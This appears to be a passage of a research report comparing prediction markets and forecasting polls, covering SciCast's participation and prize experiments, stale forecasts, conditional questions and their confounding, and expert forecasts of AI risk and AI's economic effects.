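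Only the ordinary forecasters were randomly assigned to their groups. Most of the established superforecasters chose for themselves, and 85 of 107 chose polls, where they had teammates. Most newer superforecasters stayed with the system in which they had qualified. The comparison between markets and polls is therefore less reliable for superforecasters than for ordinary forecasters.

Small groups of superforecasters beat a much larger ordinary crowd. Atanasov and colleagues took random pairs of the ten superforecaster teams, each pair with 24 to 28 people, and used the unweighted average of their forecasts. Every pair they tried beat the full formula applied to all 430 ordinary poll forecasters. But finding the superforecasters had taken three years of questions and thousands of volunteers.

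Polls are also better at showing who is skilled. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rankings in one year and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings. Still, traders who earned superforecaster status in a market did as well in the elite polls as people who earned it in a poll, though there were only 21 such traders.

Much of the 30% by which superforecasters are popularly said to beat US intelligence analysts may reflect the method of combining forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), found that the original study had compared the project's best poll formula, which also used ordinary forecasters, with a prediction market for analysts. The project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market. The analysts' market had more than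 4,300 traders and a market maker, a program that always offers a price, so having a market maker does not guarantee accurate prices.

### Does real money help?

Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that markets with strong cash incentives and thousands of traders might do better than the project's play-money markets. Real-money exchanges have since grown enough to provide some evidence on this.

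Most of the evidence concerns elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket were more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential race. But Kalshi's markets on individual House of Representatives districts ran for only six days and had few traders, and their accuracy suffered. The poll-based models use surveys of how people intend to vote, so the comparison does not show whether markets beat prediction polls, which ask people for forecasts.

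More trading doesn't always make a prediction market more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 US election cycle, with about $2.4 billion in trades. PredictIt, which limits how much each trader can stake, was more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket despite far less trading. The platforms differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that limiting stakes improves forecasts.

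*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, provides the most direct evidence for geopolitics. It describes a prediction market they ran in 2023 and 2024, which covered 55 events in three rounds and used Hanson's rule. About 300 people traded in each round, each with €10 from the organisers. The average payout was about €11, and the most anyone won in a round was €198.

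Strijbis and colleagues compared the market with two polling websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, on about 25 similar questions. The market's Brier score was 0.046 and the polls' was 0.073, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better. Almost nine-tenths of that gap comes from six of the 24 forecasts they list, all about the same Argentine presidential election. Without those six, the scores are about 0.018 and 0.022. The questions and deadlines also didn't always match, and each comparison uses the forecast from a single day. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result. Still, it shows that a small market with modest stakes can keep up with established polls.

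Even very active markets can be barely more accurate than polls. *Prediction Without Markets* found that the Las Vegas betting market on professional American football was 1% more accurate than a poll of football enthusiasts.

### Thin trading on AI questions

An organisation that tracks AI might want forecasts on hundreds of benchmarks, chip shipments and company policies, with only a few people well informed about each. An order book is a poor choice for this. Atanasov and colleagues advise against one when a question has about five or fewer ordinary forecasters. LEAP's 339 experts would reach that limit if divided among 68 questions. Even large institutions have had trouble attracting traders. The internal markets at Google, Microsoft and the CIA were all small, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*.

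A market maker lets a lone specialist trade at any time, but the expected profit may be too small to be worth the effort. If each point is worth a dollar and the market maker's liquidity parameter, *b*, is 100, a specialist who correctly believes that a question priced at 50% should be at 60% can expect to make $2 by correcting the price. Raising *b* to 2,500 increases the expected profit to $50, but the specialist would have to risk $558 and the operator could lose up to $1,733 on that question.

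The incentive is even weaker for unlikely events in the distant future. With *b* at 100, a trader who moves the chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1% risks 69 points to gain one, and may wait years to collect it. Prices on such questions will probably stay too high. Strijbis and colleagues' market, which mostly covered unlikely events, overestimated the events' probability by about 10 percentage points on average. They note that Hanson's rule can cause such errors when traders have little cash, because moving a price costs more the closer it gets to 0% or 100%.

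A poll avoids these problems. A specialist can answer in a minute without finding a trading partner or putting up money, and the organiser can pay for the answer directly. A poll also provides individual track records sooner, which matters because the existing superforecasters proved themselves on geopolitics. For complex fields such as machine learning, technicalities and colleagues think there is a 40% chance that recruiting specialists who enjoy forecasting would be better.

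Secrecy is a problem for both markets and polls, since some of the best-informed people work at AI companies. Atanasov and colleagues recount that Google stopped one of its market projects largely over concerns about sensitive data. Its chief economist, Hal Varian, said the questions Google most wanted answered were so sensitive that it feared breaking insider-trading rules. A small group of selected forecasters makes leaks less likely.

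Organisers who already run a market can easily add a poll to it. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the Good Judgment Project asked some traders to state a probability as well as place a bet. Combining the stated probabilities with the market prices gave more accurate forecasts than either alone, although both came from the same people.

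## Why do forecasters stop taking part, and what brings them back?

Polls and markets both need people to return, because a forecast made in January may be badly wrong by March. Four of ACE's five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* attributes this to the workload of about an hour a week to keep forecasts up to date. It adds that intelligence analysts may be reluctant to give numbers that somebody can later score, and that anonymity made it easier to take the risk.

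The Good Judgment Project was the exception in keeping its volunteers. Many of them spent dozens of hours a week forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Someone who forecast 24 hours a week for a ten-month season would have earned about 25 cents an hour, so money can't explain why they stayed. The case study credits regular feedback on accuracy and public recognition of the best forecasters. That is plausible, but the teams also recruited different people, so comparing them can't show how much feedback and recognition helped.

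### From sign-ups to regular forecasters

SciCast had far more sign-ups than forecasters. IARPA wanted about 10,000 subject experts to forecast about 1,000 events a year, but the 10,000 participants it later reported included everyone who registered. George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report (2015)* says that, as of December 2014, 4,152 forecasters, about 40% of those who had signed up, had made an average of 24 forecasts each.

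Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, report about 200 forecasts a day on some 800 questions in late 2014. Spread evenly, those forecasts would come to one per question every four days and one per registered user every 50 days.

Charles Twardy, who led SciCast, told the trade website IndustryTap that the project's best forecasters made thousands of forecasts a month (*Creating a “Social Process” to Answer Technology and Futurism Questions*). His figure is imprecise, but SciCast received only 200 forecasts a day, or 6,000 a month, so two people making 2,000 each would have supplied two-thirds of them. The university's data also suggest that a small core made many of the forecasts. About 67,000 of SciCast's 129,000 forecasts came from people who had been active in the previous three months, and most of the rest came from people who had since stopped.

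Activity also came in bursts. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports an average of more than 240 forecasts a day over 540 days. But in May 2014 Robin Hanson, the economist behind the market's design, wrote in *SciCast Pays Out Big!* that the site was averaging fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day. With 473 questions open, that is at most one forecast per question every eight days. The team wanted at least 150 forecasts a day and often got them, but couldn't sustain that rate.

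The people who stayed on SciCast were unrepresentative of scientists. About 80% of those who answered its surveys were men, a quarter had doctorates, and in 2014 a third were over 60. About 80% of the site's traffic came from the United States, according to Google Analytics. George Mason University described the participants as educated American men with "spare time". Only about 245 people answered the surveys, mostly the busiest forecasters, so the results describe the core better than the 11,000 who registered. Still, an open website tends to keep people with free time, and few leading AI researchers have much of it.

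### How many forecasters a question needs

Losing participants matters less if a question needs only a few people. The Brier score gives a way to estimate how many. If a crowd forecasts *r* when the best available estimate is *p*, its expected score is worse by (*r* − *p*)² than if it had forecast *p*. Averaging *n* forecasts reduces this penalty by cancelling random errors, but it can't cancel errors that everyone shares.

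Suppose each person's forecast typically misses the best estimate by 20 percentage points, and that a share *s* of the squared error is common to everyone, perhaps because they all read the same misleading article. The average of *n* forecasts then has an expected penalty of

0.04 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Forecasters | Penalty if errors are independent | Penalty if half the squared error is shared |
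|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0202 |

On the same 0-to-1 scale as these penalties, superforecasters' polls beat ordinary polls by about 0.024 in the fourth year of ACE. Going from one forecaster to ten cuts the penalty by up to one and a half times that difference, while going from 20 to 100 barely reduces it. If forecasters share half their squared error, even a crowd of thousands would still have a penalty of 0.02.

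On this model, ten to twenty people per question is a reasonable target. The model leaves out the information that extra people may bring and nobody else has, which extremizing can use. But the evidence from ACE suggests that the quality of a crowd matters more than its size, since the elite crowds that Atanasov and colleagues studied beat ordinary ones three times as large.

A large pool is still useful for finding those elite forecasters. To pick 60 people from the top 2%, an organiser needs 3,000 who stay long enough to build a track record. If only 40% of sign-ups make a forecast, as at SciCast, the organiser needs at least 7,500 sign-ups, and more if some forecasters quit early.

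### What stale forecasts do

The target of ten to twenty assumes that everyone's forecast is current. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a certain model within 100 days, and the release is equally likely on any day until it happens. A forecaster who starts at 50% should be at 29% after 50 days without a release, and at 7% after 90 days. A forecaster who never updates has an expected penalty of 0.04 after 50 days and 0.19 after 90, even if there has been no news. The penalty at 50 days is already nearly twice the superforecasters' advantage.

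A crowd's combined forecast can obscure the fact that most members have stopped updating. If 20 people forecast 50% on the first day and only five return on day 90, all changing their forecasts to 7%, the mean of all 20 latest forecasts is 39% and the median is still 50%.

Giving old forecasts less weight fixes this, but it also reduces the number of forecasts that effectively count. The average SciCast question received one forecast every four days. At that rate, Baron and colleagues' factor of 0.6 a day gives the latest three forecasts weights of 1, 0.13 and 0.02. The square of the sum of these weights, divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.3, which means the weighted average cancels only as much random error as 1.3 equally weighted forecasts would. A poll with SciCast's traffic and this rule would therefore have relied on little more than one person's opinion.

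Under the same rule, an effective crowd of ten would need about 2.5 forecasts per question per day. For 800 questions, that is 2,000 forecasts a day, ten times what SciCast was getting.

Questions whose forecasts go out of date slowly need far fewer new ones. If a forecast's weight falls by only 5% a day, which halves it in about two weeks, one new forecast every four days gives an effective crowd of about ten. An organiser could therefore ask for frequent updates on questions about next month's model releases and much less frequent ones on questions about 2040.

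Superforecasters help here too, because they return more often. On a typical Good Judgment Project question, a superforecaster made a forecast roughly every 13 days, and an ordinary team member every 64 days. At those rates, 26 superforecasters would supply as many updates as 127 ordinary team members.

SciCast was a market, so its price stayed where the last trader had left it instead of averaging old forecasts. An unchanged price may therefore mean that everybody agrees or that nobody has looked. SciCast partly solved this problem by letting users record that they agreed with the current estimate.

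It also had trouble with specialists who made one careful forecast and left, because other traders could then move the price away and the specialist wouldn't be there to move it back. The team tried a tool that repeated people's forecasts automatically, but switched it off because users could exploit a flaw in it to gain points. The team then let users connect their own programs to the market, and one user published a program that stores a list of beliefs and trades on them repeatedly.

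In SciCast, people who forecast more often were barely more accurate. George Mason University found a correlation of −0.04 between a person's number of forecasts and their Brier score. Frequent updating was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but the two results may not conflict because they use different measures. SciCast counted a person's forecasts over the whole site, so one forecast on each of 100 questions counted the same as ten forecasts on each of ten questions.

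### Paying people to forecast

DAGGRE paid its users $3,000 a month in total, according to Hanson and colleagues, or about $10 for each of its 300 monthly users. The payments did not depend on accuracy. SciCast planned to attract ten times as many users without paying them. Hanson wrote in May 2014 that many people in academia and government doubted that paying would help, because they believed a sense of involvement motivates people better than money does. SciCast then tested whether it would.

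The first trial ran from 26 May to 20 June 2014. On Wednesdays participants could win a badge for their profile, on Fridays a $25 Amazon gift card, and on Tuesdays both. Each prize day, the organisers drew 60 winners at random from that day's valid forecasts and comments. At the old rate of activity, nearly every forecast would have won. The gift cards totalled $1,500 per gift-card day, so if activity rose to 300 forecasts and comments, each would earn $5 on average. The gift cards could cost at most $12,000 over the four weeks.

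Laskey and colleagues reported that small payments produced large spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. According to George Mason University, the extra activity did not hurt accuracy.

The spikes probably overstate the gain, because participants knew the prize days in advance and could save their forecasts for them. If many more forecasts left accuracy unchanged, the extra ones may have added little, although they could still have kept neglected questions up to date.

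The organisers also rewarded accuracy in a second four-week trial, around July 2014, but they measured it only a few weeks after each trade, when many questions were still open. The university concluded that the trial was too small and weak to detect an effect.

The organisers then ran a four-month contest, from 7 November 2014 to 6 March 2015, offering $2,250 in gift cards to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135. Those prizes add up to $64,125, though Hanson gave the total as $86,000 in *SciCast Pays Huge*. Even the smaller total is about $16,000 a month, more than five times what DAGGRE had paid, or about $2.70 per forecast at 200 forecasts a day.

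Participants earned points by moving prices towards the right answer, as in Hanson's market maker. The ranking also counted the expected value of bets on unresolved questions. About half the questions were eligible for prizes at any time. In the experiment, which used more than 300 matched questions, eligibility changed from month to month, so the organisers could compare how people treated similar questions with and without a reward.

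Questions were three times as active while eligible, and each forecast added fifteen times as much information, so eligible questions gained about forty times as much information overall. The university measured information in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability given to the answer that turns out to be right. Moving that probability from 1% to 2% adds one bit, while moving it from 97% to 98% adds only 0.015.

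That figure is partly a product of the design. Suppose each half of the questions would have received 100 forecasts without prizes, and the contest only led people to move 50 forecasts from the ineligible half to the eligible half. The eligible questions would then have three times as many forecasts as the others, 150 to 50, with no increase in the total. Participants had a good reason to do this, because they could earn prize points in February with news they held back in January.

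The prizes probably improved accuracy as well as moving effort around, but by less than the average scores suggest. Forecasts on the experiment's questions scored better than those on other questions, and better than SciCast's average before the contest. Twardy later gave the average error as 0.3 for SciCast overall and 0.1 with prizes, where a coin toss would score 0.5. But the questions outside the experiment all had longer to run, and distant events are harder to forecast. In the Good Judgment Project, the scores of untrained people working alone improved by more than 40% between a question's first week and its last, so timing alone could account for much of the gap.

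Contests like this also reward people for gaming them. The most common fraud the university detected used two accounts. Suppose the fair price of a question is 50%. The first account pushes the price down to 10%, and the second pushes it back to 50%. At SciCast's rate of 100 points per bit, the second account gains 232 points if the event happens and loses 85 if it doesn't, an expected gain of about 74 points. The first account expects to lose the same amount, but its owner doesn't care, because only the second account is competing for a prize. The two trades add no information to the market, but the site still records them as forecasts.

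The prize structure also encouraged risk-taking. The person in 15th place won $2,025 more than the person in 16th, so anyone near the cutoff had a strong reason to gamble. Smaller prizes for more people would weaken that incentive, and a poll can weaken it further by paying each forecaster according to a proper scoring rule.

Payment doesn't necessarily bring back people who have left. When SciCast offered chances to win $100 gift cards for completing surveys, the number of people who had completed them rose from about 170 to 245, mainly because its most active forecasters responded. In the Replication Markets project, people bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports that participation rose after the project added monthly prizes, but the project also used leaderboards and reminder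 emails, so the prizes may not explain the whole increase.

SciCast also tried to reach specialists through professional societies, including IEEE, for engineers, and ISACA, for people who audit and secure computer systems. Together, the two contributed more than 30 questions and encouraged their members to take part. People may be more willing to return to questions that come from their own field, though nobody tested this.

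### Changing the website

Improving a forecasting site's web pages costs less than offering prizes. George Mason University's *Welcome to the SciCast Group Project Site* (2014) describes how three engineering students, Kevin Connor, Andrew Kreeger and Neil Wood, worked with SciCast on its opening page in spring 2014. They set up an A/B test, which shows different visitors different versions of a page, to see whether a proposed design would lead more of them to register. They also ran a focus group to learn why visitors behaved as they did.

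The students concluded that fewer visitors would leave immediately if the opening page showed popular questions. They also recommended suggesting questions to users, as long as the suggestions were easy to see.

SciCast later built a system that recommended questions and compared it with random suggestions. George Mason University found no significant difference in the number of forecasts. This may be because forecasters ignored the rotating display where the suggestions appeared, a problem the students had warned about. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a prominent list of well-chosen questions would help.

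Registration was the wrong target for SciCast because most of its more than 11,000 registered users never became forecasters. If 40% of registrants forecast, 1,000 more sign-ups would add 400 forecasters, while raising the share to 50% among the existing 11,000 would add 1,100. A test aimed at increasing forecasting would measure how many people return after a month.

### Inviting a panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the sign-up problem by choosing its members. Its organisers survey the same experts each month, so they can see who has not replied and remind them. The experts only have to set aside time once a month instead of watching a website for news.

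A panel can still shrink over time. LEAP's schedule allows for 43 monthly surveys by the end of 2028. If 1% of the remaining experts dropped out after each one, 222 of the 339 would be left for the last. At 2% the number falls to 145, and at 5% to 39. Small groups would become too small for reliable comparisons first. The panel's 68 economists would fall to 29 at 2%, and to eight at 5%, too few to compare reliably with other professions.

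Who leaves matters as much as how many people leave. Suppose that half of 300 experts give an AI milestone a 10% chance and the other half give it 50%, for an average of 30%. If 40% of the sceptics and 10% of the others then leave, the average rises to 34%, although nobody has changed their mind. A reader would mistake this for growing confidence in rapid AI progress. Before reporting any change in expert opinion, organisers should check for this effect by comparing only the people who answered both surveys.

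An invited panel also lets organisers decide which questions people work on. If each of 339 experts answered five assigned questions a month, 200 questions would each receive a forecast about every three and a half days. For slow-moving questions, where forecasts lose 5% of their weight a day, that would give an effective crowd of about eleven. SciCast had more than 10,000 registered users and many more questions, but could not direct users to the questions that needed attention.

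## Can crowds answer "if this happens, will that happen?"

Governments often want to know what would follow from an event that may never happen. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs. An example is "If an AI model helps someone black out a power grid before 2028, will the US Congress pass a law on AI testing within a year?" If no such attack happens, the organiser voids the question and nobody's score changes.

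Conditional questions are useful because much AI policy is preparation for events that may or may not happen. An agency drafting emergency rules needs to know in advance which warning signs matter. A legislature considering a licensing law wants to know the chance of a serious accident with the law and without it, but a single forecast of 15% combines the two chances.

Metaculus introduced a format for such questions in February 2023. Users choose a "parent" question and a "child" question from those already on the site (Metaculus, *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). Forecasters then give the child's probability twice, once assuming that the parent resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happens.

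### What a rare condition costs

Voiding a conditional question when its condition doesn't occur gives forecasters no reason to lie. If the condition has a 10% chance, a forecaster's expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if the condition were certain, and the honest conditional probability still minimises it. But forecasters have much less reason to work hard. An error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected penalty on an ordinary question and only 0.004 on this one, so anyone competing for a prize does better to spend their time on other questions.

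The organiser also learns very little, because they can score a question only if its condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance, 200 questions yield about 20 that the organiser can score, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. Telling a correct 80% from an overconfident 100% takes 64 resolved questions, so the organiser would have to ask 640. Telling 80% from 70% would mean asking about 2,560.

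Asking about both branches doesn't solve the problem, because about 180 of the 200 scores would come from the branch in which the condition failed. A crowd could get an excellent average score even if its forecasts for the rare branch were terrible.

An organiser can avoid voided questions by asking for the chance of the condition and the chance that both events happen, since both questions always resolve. If forecasters give the condition a 10% chance and both events together a 3% chance, the implied conditional probability is 30%. But dividing by a small number magnifies mistakes. If the crowd says 4% instead of 3%, the conditional probability rises from 30% to 40%.

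### How accurate are the answers?

There is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected conditional forecasts about AI risk in *Conditional Trees* and called the practice relatively new, with many problems still to solve. ACE's large experiments do not settle how accurate such forecasts are, because they randomised how people worked rather than whether their questions had conditions.

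Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, a tournament of conditional questions, was planned to have about 60 of them over 14 months, one a week, and closed at the end of 2024. Each question asks for two forecasts, one if the condition happens and one if it doesn't, and only one of them can be scored, so the tournament could yield about 60 scores. If the conditions had a 30% chance on average, only about 18 of those scores would come from conditions that came true. With so few scores, even a careful analysis could detect only large errors.

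A better test would compare conditional forecasts with ordinary ones on matched questions. Organisers could ask one group for the chance of B if A happens, wait for A to happen, and then ask a similar group for the chance of B. If the groups agree, the first group correctly anticipated how people would react to the news. A has to happen for this test, but B doesn't have to resolve, so the test could provide evidence within a few years about forecasts for 2050. McCaslin and colleagues propose a version of it for their own questions, checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

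Organisers can check a forecaster's answers for contradictions without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 10% chance, and gives B a 50% chance if A happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These answers are consistent only if the forecaster also gives B a 23% chance overall (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2).

Even paid professionals make such mistakes. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress and invited them to correct contradictions. They then fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions were still impossible to reconcile with one another, though some of the conflicts may come from the fitting.

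### A correct conditional forecast is not the effect of an action

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose that warning signs of a dangerous AI system appear with probability 30%. A law passes with probability 80% if they appear and 10% if they don't. A serious incident follows with probability 40% if the signs appear and 5% if they don't, whether or not the law passes. The table shows the expected results in 200 such cases.

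| Situation | Chance | Cases in 200 | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs, law passes | 24% | 48 | 40% |
| Warning signs, no law | 6% | 12 | 40% |
| No warning signs, law passes | 7% | 14 | 5% |
| No warning signs, no law | 63% | 126 | 5% |

The law passes in 62 cases, and about 20 of them (32%) have an incident. It fails in 138 cases, and about 11 of them (8%) have an incident. A well-calibrated crowd would therefore answer 32% with the law and 8% without it. Warning signs are a confounder, because they influence both whether the law passes and whether an incident occurs, so this gap does not show that the law quadruples the danger.

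The bias can also hide a real benefit. If the law halved the chance of an incident in every situation, the correct conditional forecasts would still be 16% with the law and 8% without it, so the law would appear to double the risk.

Proper scoring rules don't correct this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that when a strictly proper rule is applied to conditional forecasts, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability that people would observe when the condition occurs. In the original example, the incident has a 15.5% chance whether or not anyone imposes the law. If the law passed, a forecaster who understood this and answered 15.5% for both branches would expect a Brier score 0.028 worse than that of the forecaster who answered 32%.

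The forecast is still useful as a warning. A reader who knows only that the law has passed should raise their estimate of an incident to 32%, because the law's passage is evidence of warning signs. The forecast misleads only someone using it to decide whether to pass the law.

The point has come up repeatedly in arguments about futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by comparing conditional market prices. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made it in 2015 with the example of a US presidential election. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) compared conditional markets with observational studies, in which researchers observe people without intervening. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but largely because they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke.

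Three remedies can narrow the gap between the conditional forecast and the effect of the action, and each has a cost.

An organiser can control for the confounder by asking forecasters about each of the table's four rows separately. They would then give 40% if warning signs appear and 5% if they don't, with or without the law, so the law's apparent effect disappears. But only 12 of the 200 cases have warning signs and no law, and only 14 have the law and no warning signs. The organiser also has to know the confounder and write a resolvable question about it.

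Private motives are hard to handle this way. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, Dynomight imagines a rumour that the chair of Tesla's board secretly wants to ruin Elon Musk. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true and she may go on to damage the company. Traders would therefore expect a lower share price after the firing, even if they thought a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk. Similarly, a government that passes an emergency AI law may have seen classified evidence, so a forecast that assumes the law passes may reflect that possibility as well as the law's effects.

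According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the bias arises when new information arrives after the market sets a price but before somebody decides. If the legislature votes tomorrow and everyone already knows whether warning signs have appeared, forecasters will give the same chance of an incident with or without the law. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* therefore recommends announcing when the decision will happen, measuring prices over a short period just before it, and letting the decision-makers trade so that prices reflect what they know. That last step will be difficult in AI, where companies and governments guard the most relevant information.

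An experiment showed how much timing matters. Dynomight had proposed a market that would choose which of two coins to toss. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails, so coin A is slightly better. But suppose traders know they will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the market will choose A instead, and anyone who bought B will get a refund. Buying B therefore carries almost no risk, so traders should bid its price far above A's.

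Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. Dynomight reported that traders bid B well above A, and that prices were right again by the close. Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased. When nobody knows in advance when the decision will be made, he suggests holding a market before each possible decision time, with A, B and wait as the options.

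**Some decisions can be made at random.** If a lottery sometimes overrides the decision, confounders can't explain the difference in outcomes between the cases it picks and the rest. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise be accepted, which is less harmful than randomly adopting bad ones. A reader of his post asked whether the market would also need to be conditional on the decision being random, and the worked example suggests that it would. Rejecting 5% of the laws that would have passed raises the chance of an incident without the law from 8% to only about 9%, because the random rejections are far outnumbered by cases in which nobody wanted the law. Forecasters asked specifically about random rejections would correctly say 32%, the same as with the law, but such rejections occur in only about three of the 200 cases.

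Randomness also improves traders' incentives. Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market always cancels contracts whose final price falls below a threshold. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a way around this, in which the decision maker usually chooses the option with the best price but gives every option some chance of being selected. Payoffs must then grow as an option's chance of selection shrinks, so a trader betting on an option with a 2% chance would face stakes 50 times the normal size.

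A parliament will not decide laws at random, but an agency could randomise smaller decisions, such as which AI companies to inspect first. For most large decisions, conditional forecasts are best treated as one piece of observational evidence, as Dynomight also recommends.

### Choosing conditions worth asking about

Most conditional questions yield little data, so an organiser needs to choose them well. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to do this. They interviewed 21 experts, mostly specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then asked for an event by about 2030 that was at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot if it happened, and repeated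 the exercise for later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of those that follow. Interviewees took about ten minutes to learn the method.

The team turned the interviews into 75 questions and measured how informative they were. Write *p* for a forecaster's current probability of the final outcome and *q* for the probability after learning an answer. The value of moving from *p* to *q* is

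*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects from the update. A question's value of information is the average of *D* over its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value, and so does a question about a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

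McCaslin and colleagues divide this by the value of learning the final outcome itself, which is the most the forecaster could gain. In the AI law example, learning whether warning signs will appear would remove 21% of the uncertainty about an incident. Learning whether the law will pass would remove 10%, even though the law does nothing. The measure identifies good warning signs rather than good policies, and the team did not require the links it measures to be causal.

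Sceptics have less room to update than worried experts, and dividing by the maximum puts both groups on the same scale. The eight superforecasters who rated the questions gave extinction an average chance of 0.25%, while 11 worried experts gave it 16.8%. If someone gives extinction a 0.25% chance and a warning sign a 10% chance, the warning sign can raise the extinction estimate to at most 2.5%, because both events together can't be more likely than extinction alone.

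The team compared 13 interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Superforecasters found nine of the 13 more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). The best one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction. A question about AI systems blocking many people from their money, votes or movement would remove 3.6%. The best platform question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved superintelligence alignment, would remove 0.28%.

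The ninefold gap is probably an overestimate. The same eight superforecasters had helped choose which interview questions reached the final survey. The platform questions were chosen for popularity and were not written to predict extinction. The averages also depended heavily on a few strong opinions, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. Still, a question written to change minds about extinction would plausibly do so more than one written to attract traders.

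Even the best question leaves about 94% of the uncertainty in place, so a tree needs several. McCaslin and colleagues asked each superforecaster to rate every combination of answers to four questions, which meant 16 scenarios, and ten questions would have required 1,024. Forecasts can also take decades to resolve. The institute later put its best questions on Metaculus, along with four conditional pairs linking them to extinction, in a series that Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists as ending in 2100.

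*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people fill in someone else's tree with their own probabilities to see where the two of them disagree. This use of a tree does not depend on scoring.

### What economists expect if AI moves fast

Karger and colleagues used conditional questions to find out why people disagree about AI's effect on the US economy, in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, about 3% of whom finished, and kept responses from 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

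Respondents read about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions covered what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

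On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts stay close to recent trends overall, but change noticeably under the rapid scenario.

| Economists' median forecast | Recent figure | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
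| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The researchers at AI companies and policy institutes expected more growth under rapid progress, 5.3% a year by 2050. No median forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data shown in the survey.

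An organiser can reuse conditional forecasts when opinions about AI progress shift. The economists' median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. If new evidence raised the chance of rapid progress to 50% and left moderate at 40% and slow at 10%, the same medians would give 2.9%. LEAP respondents in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance, but their economic forecasts differed little.

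The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining all the economists' probability distributions into one and splitting its variance into four parts.

| Source of the variance | Growth to 2030 | Share working or seeking work, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
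| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about the effects of AI progress at a given speed than about the speed itself. The first disagreement accounts for about 40% of the variance in their forecasts of the share of people working in 2050.

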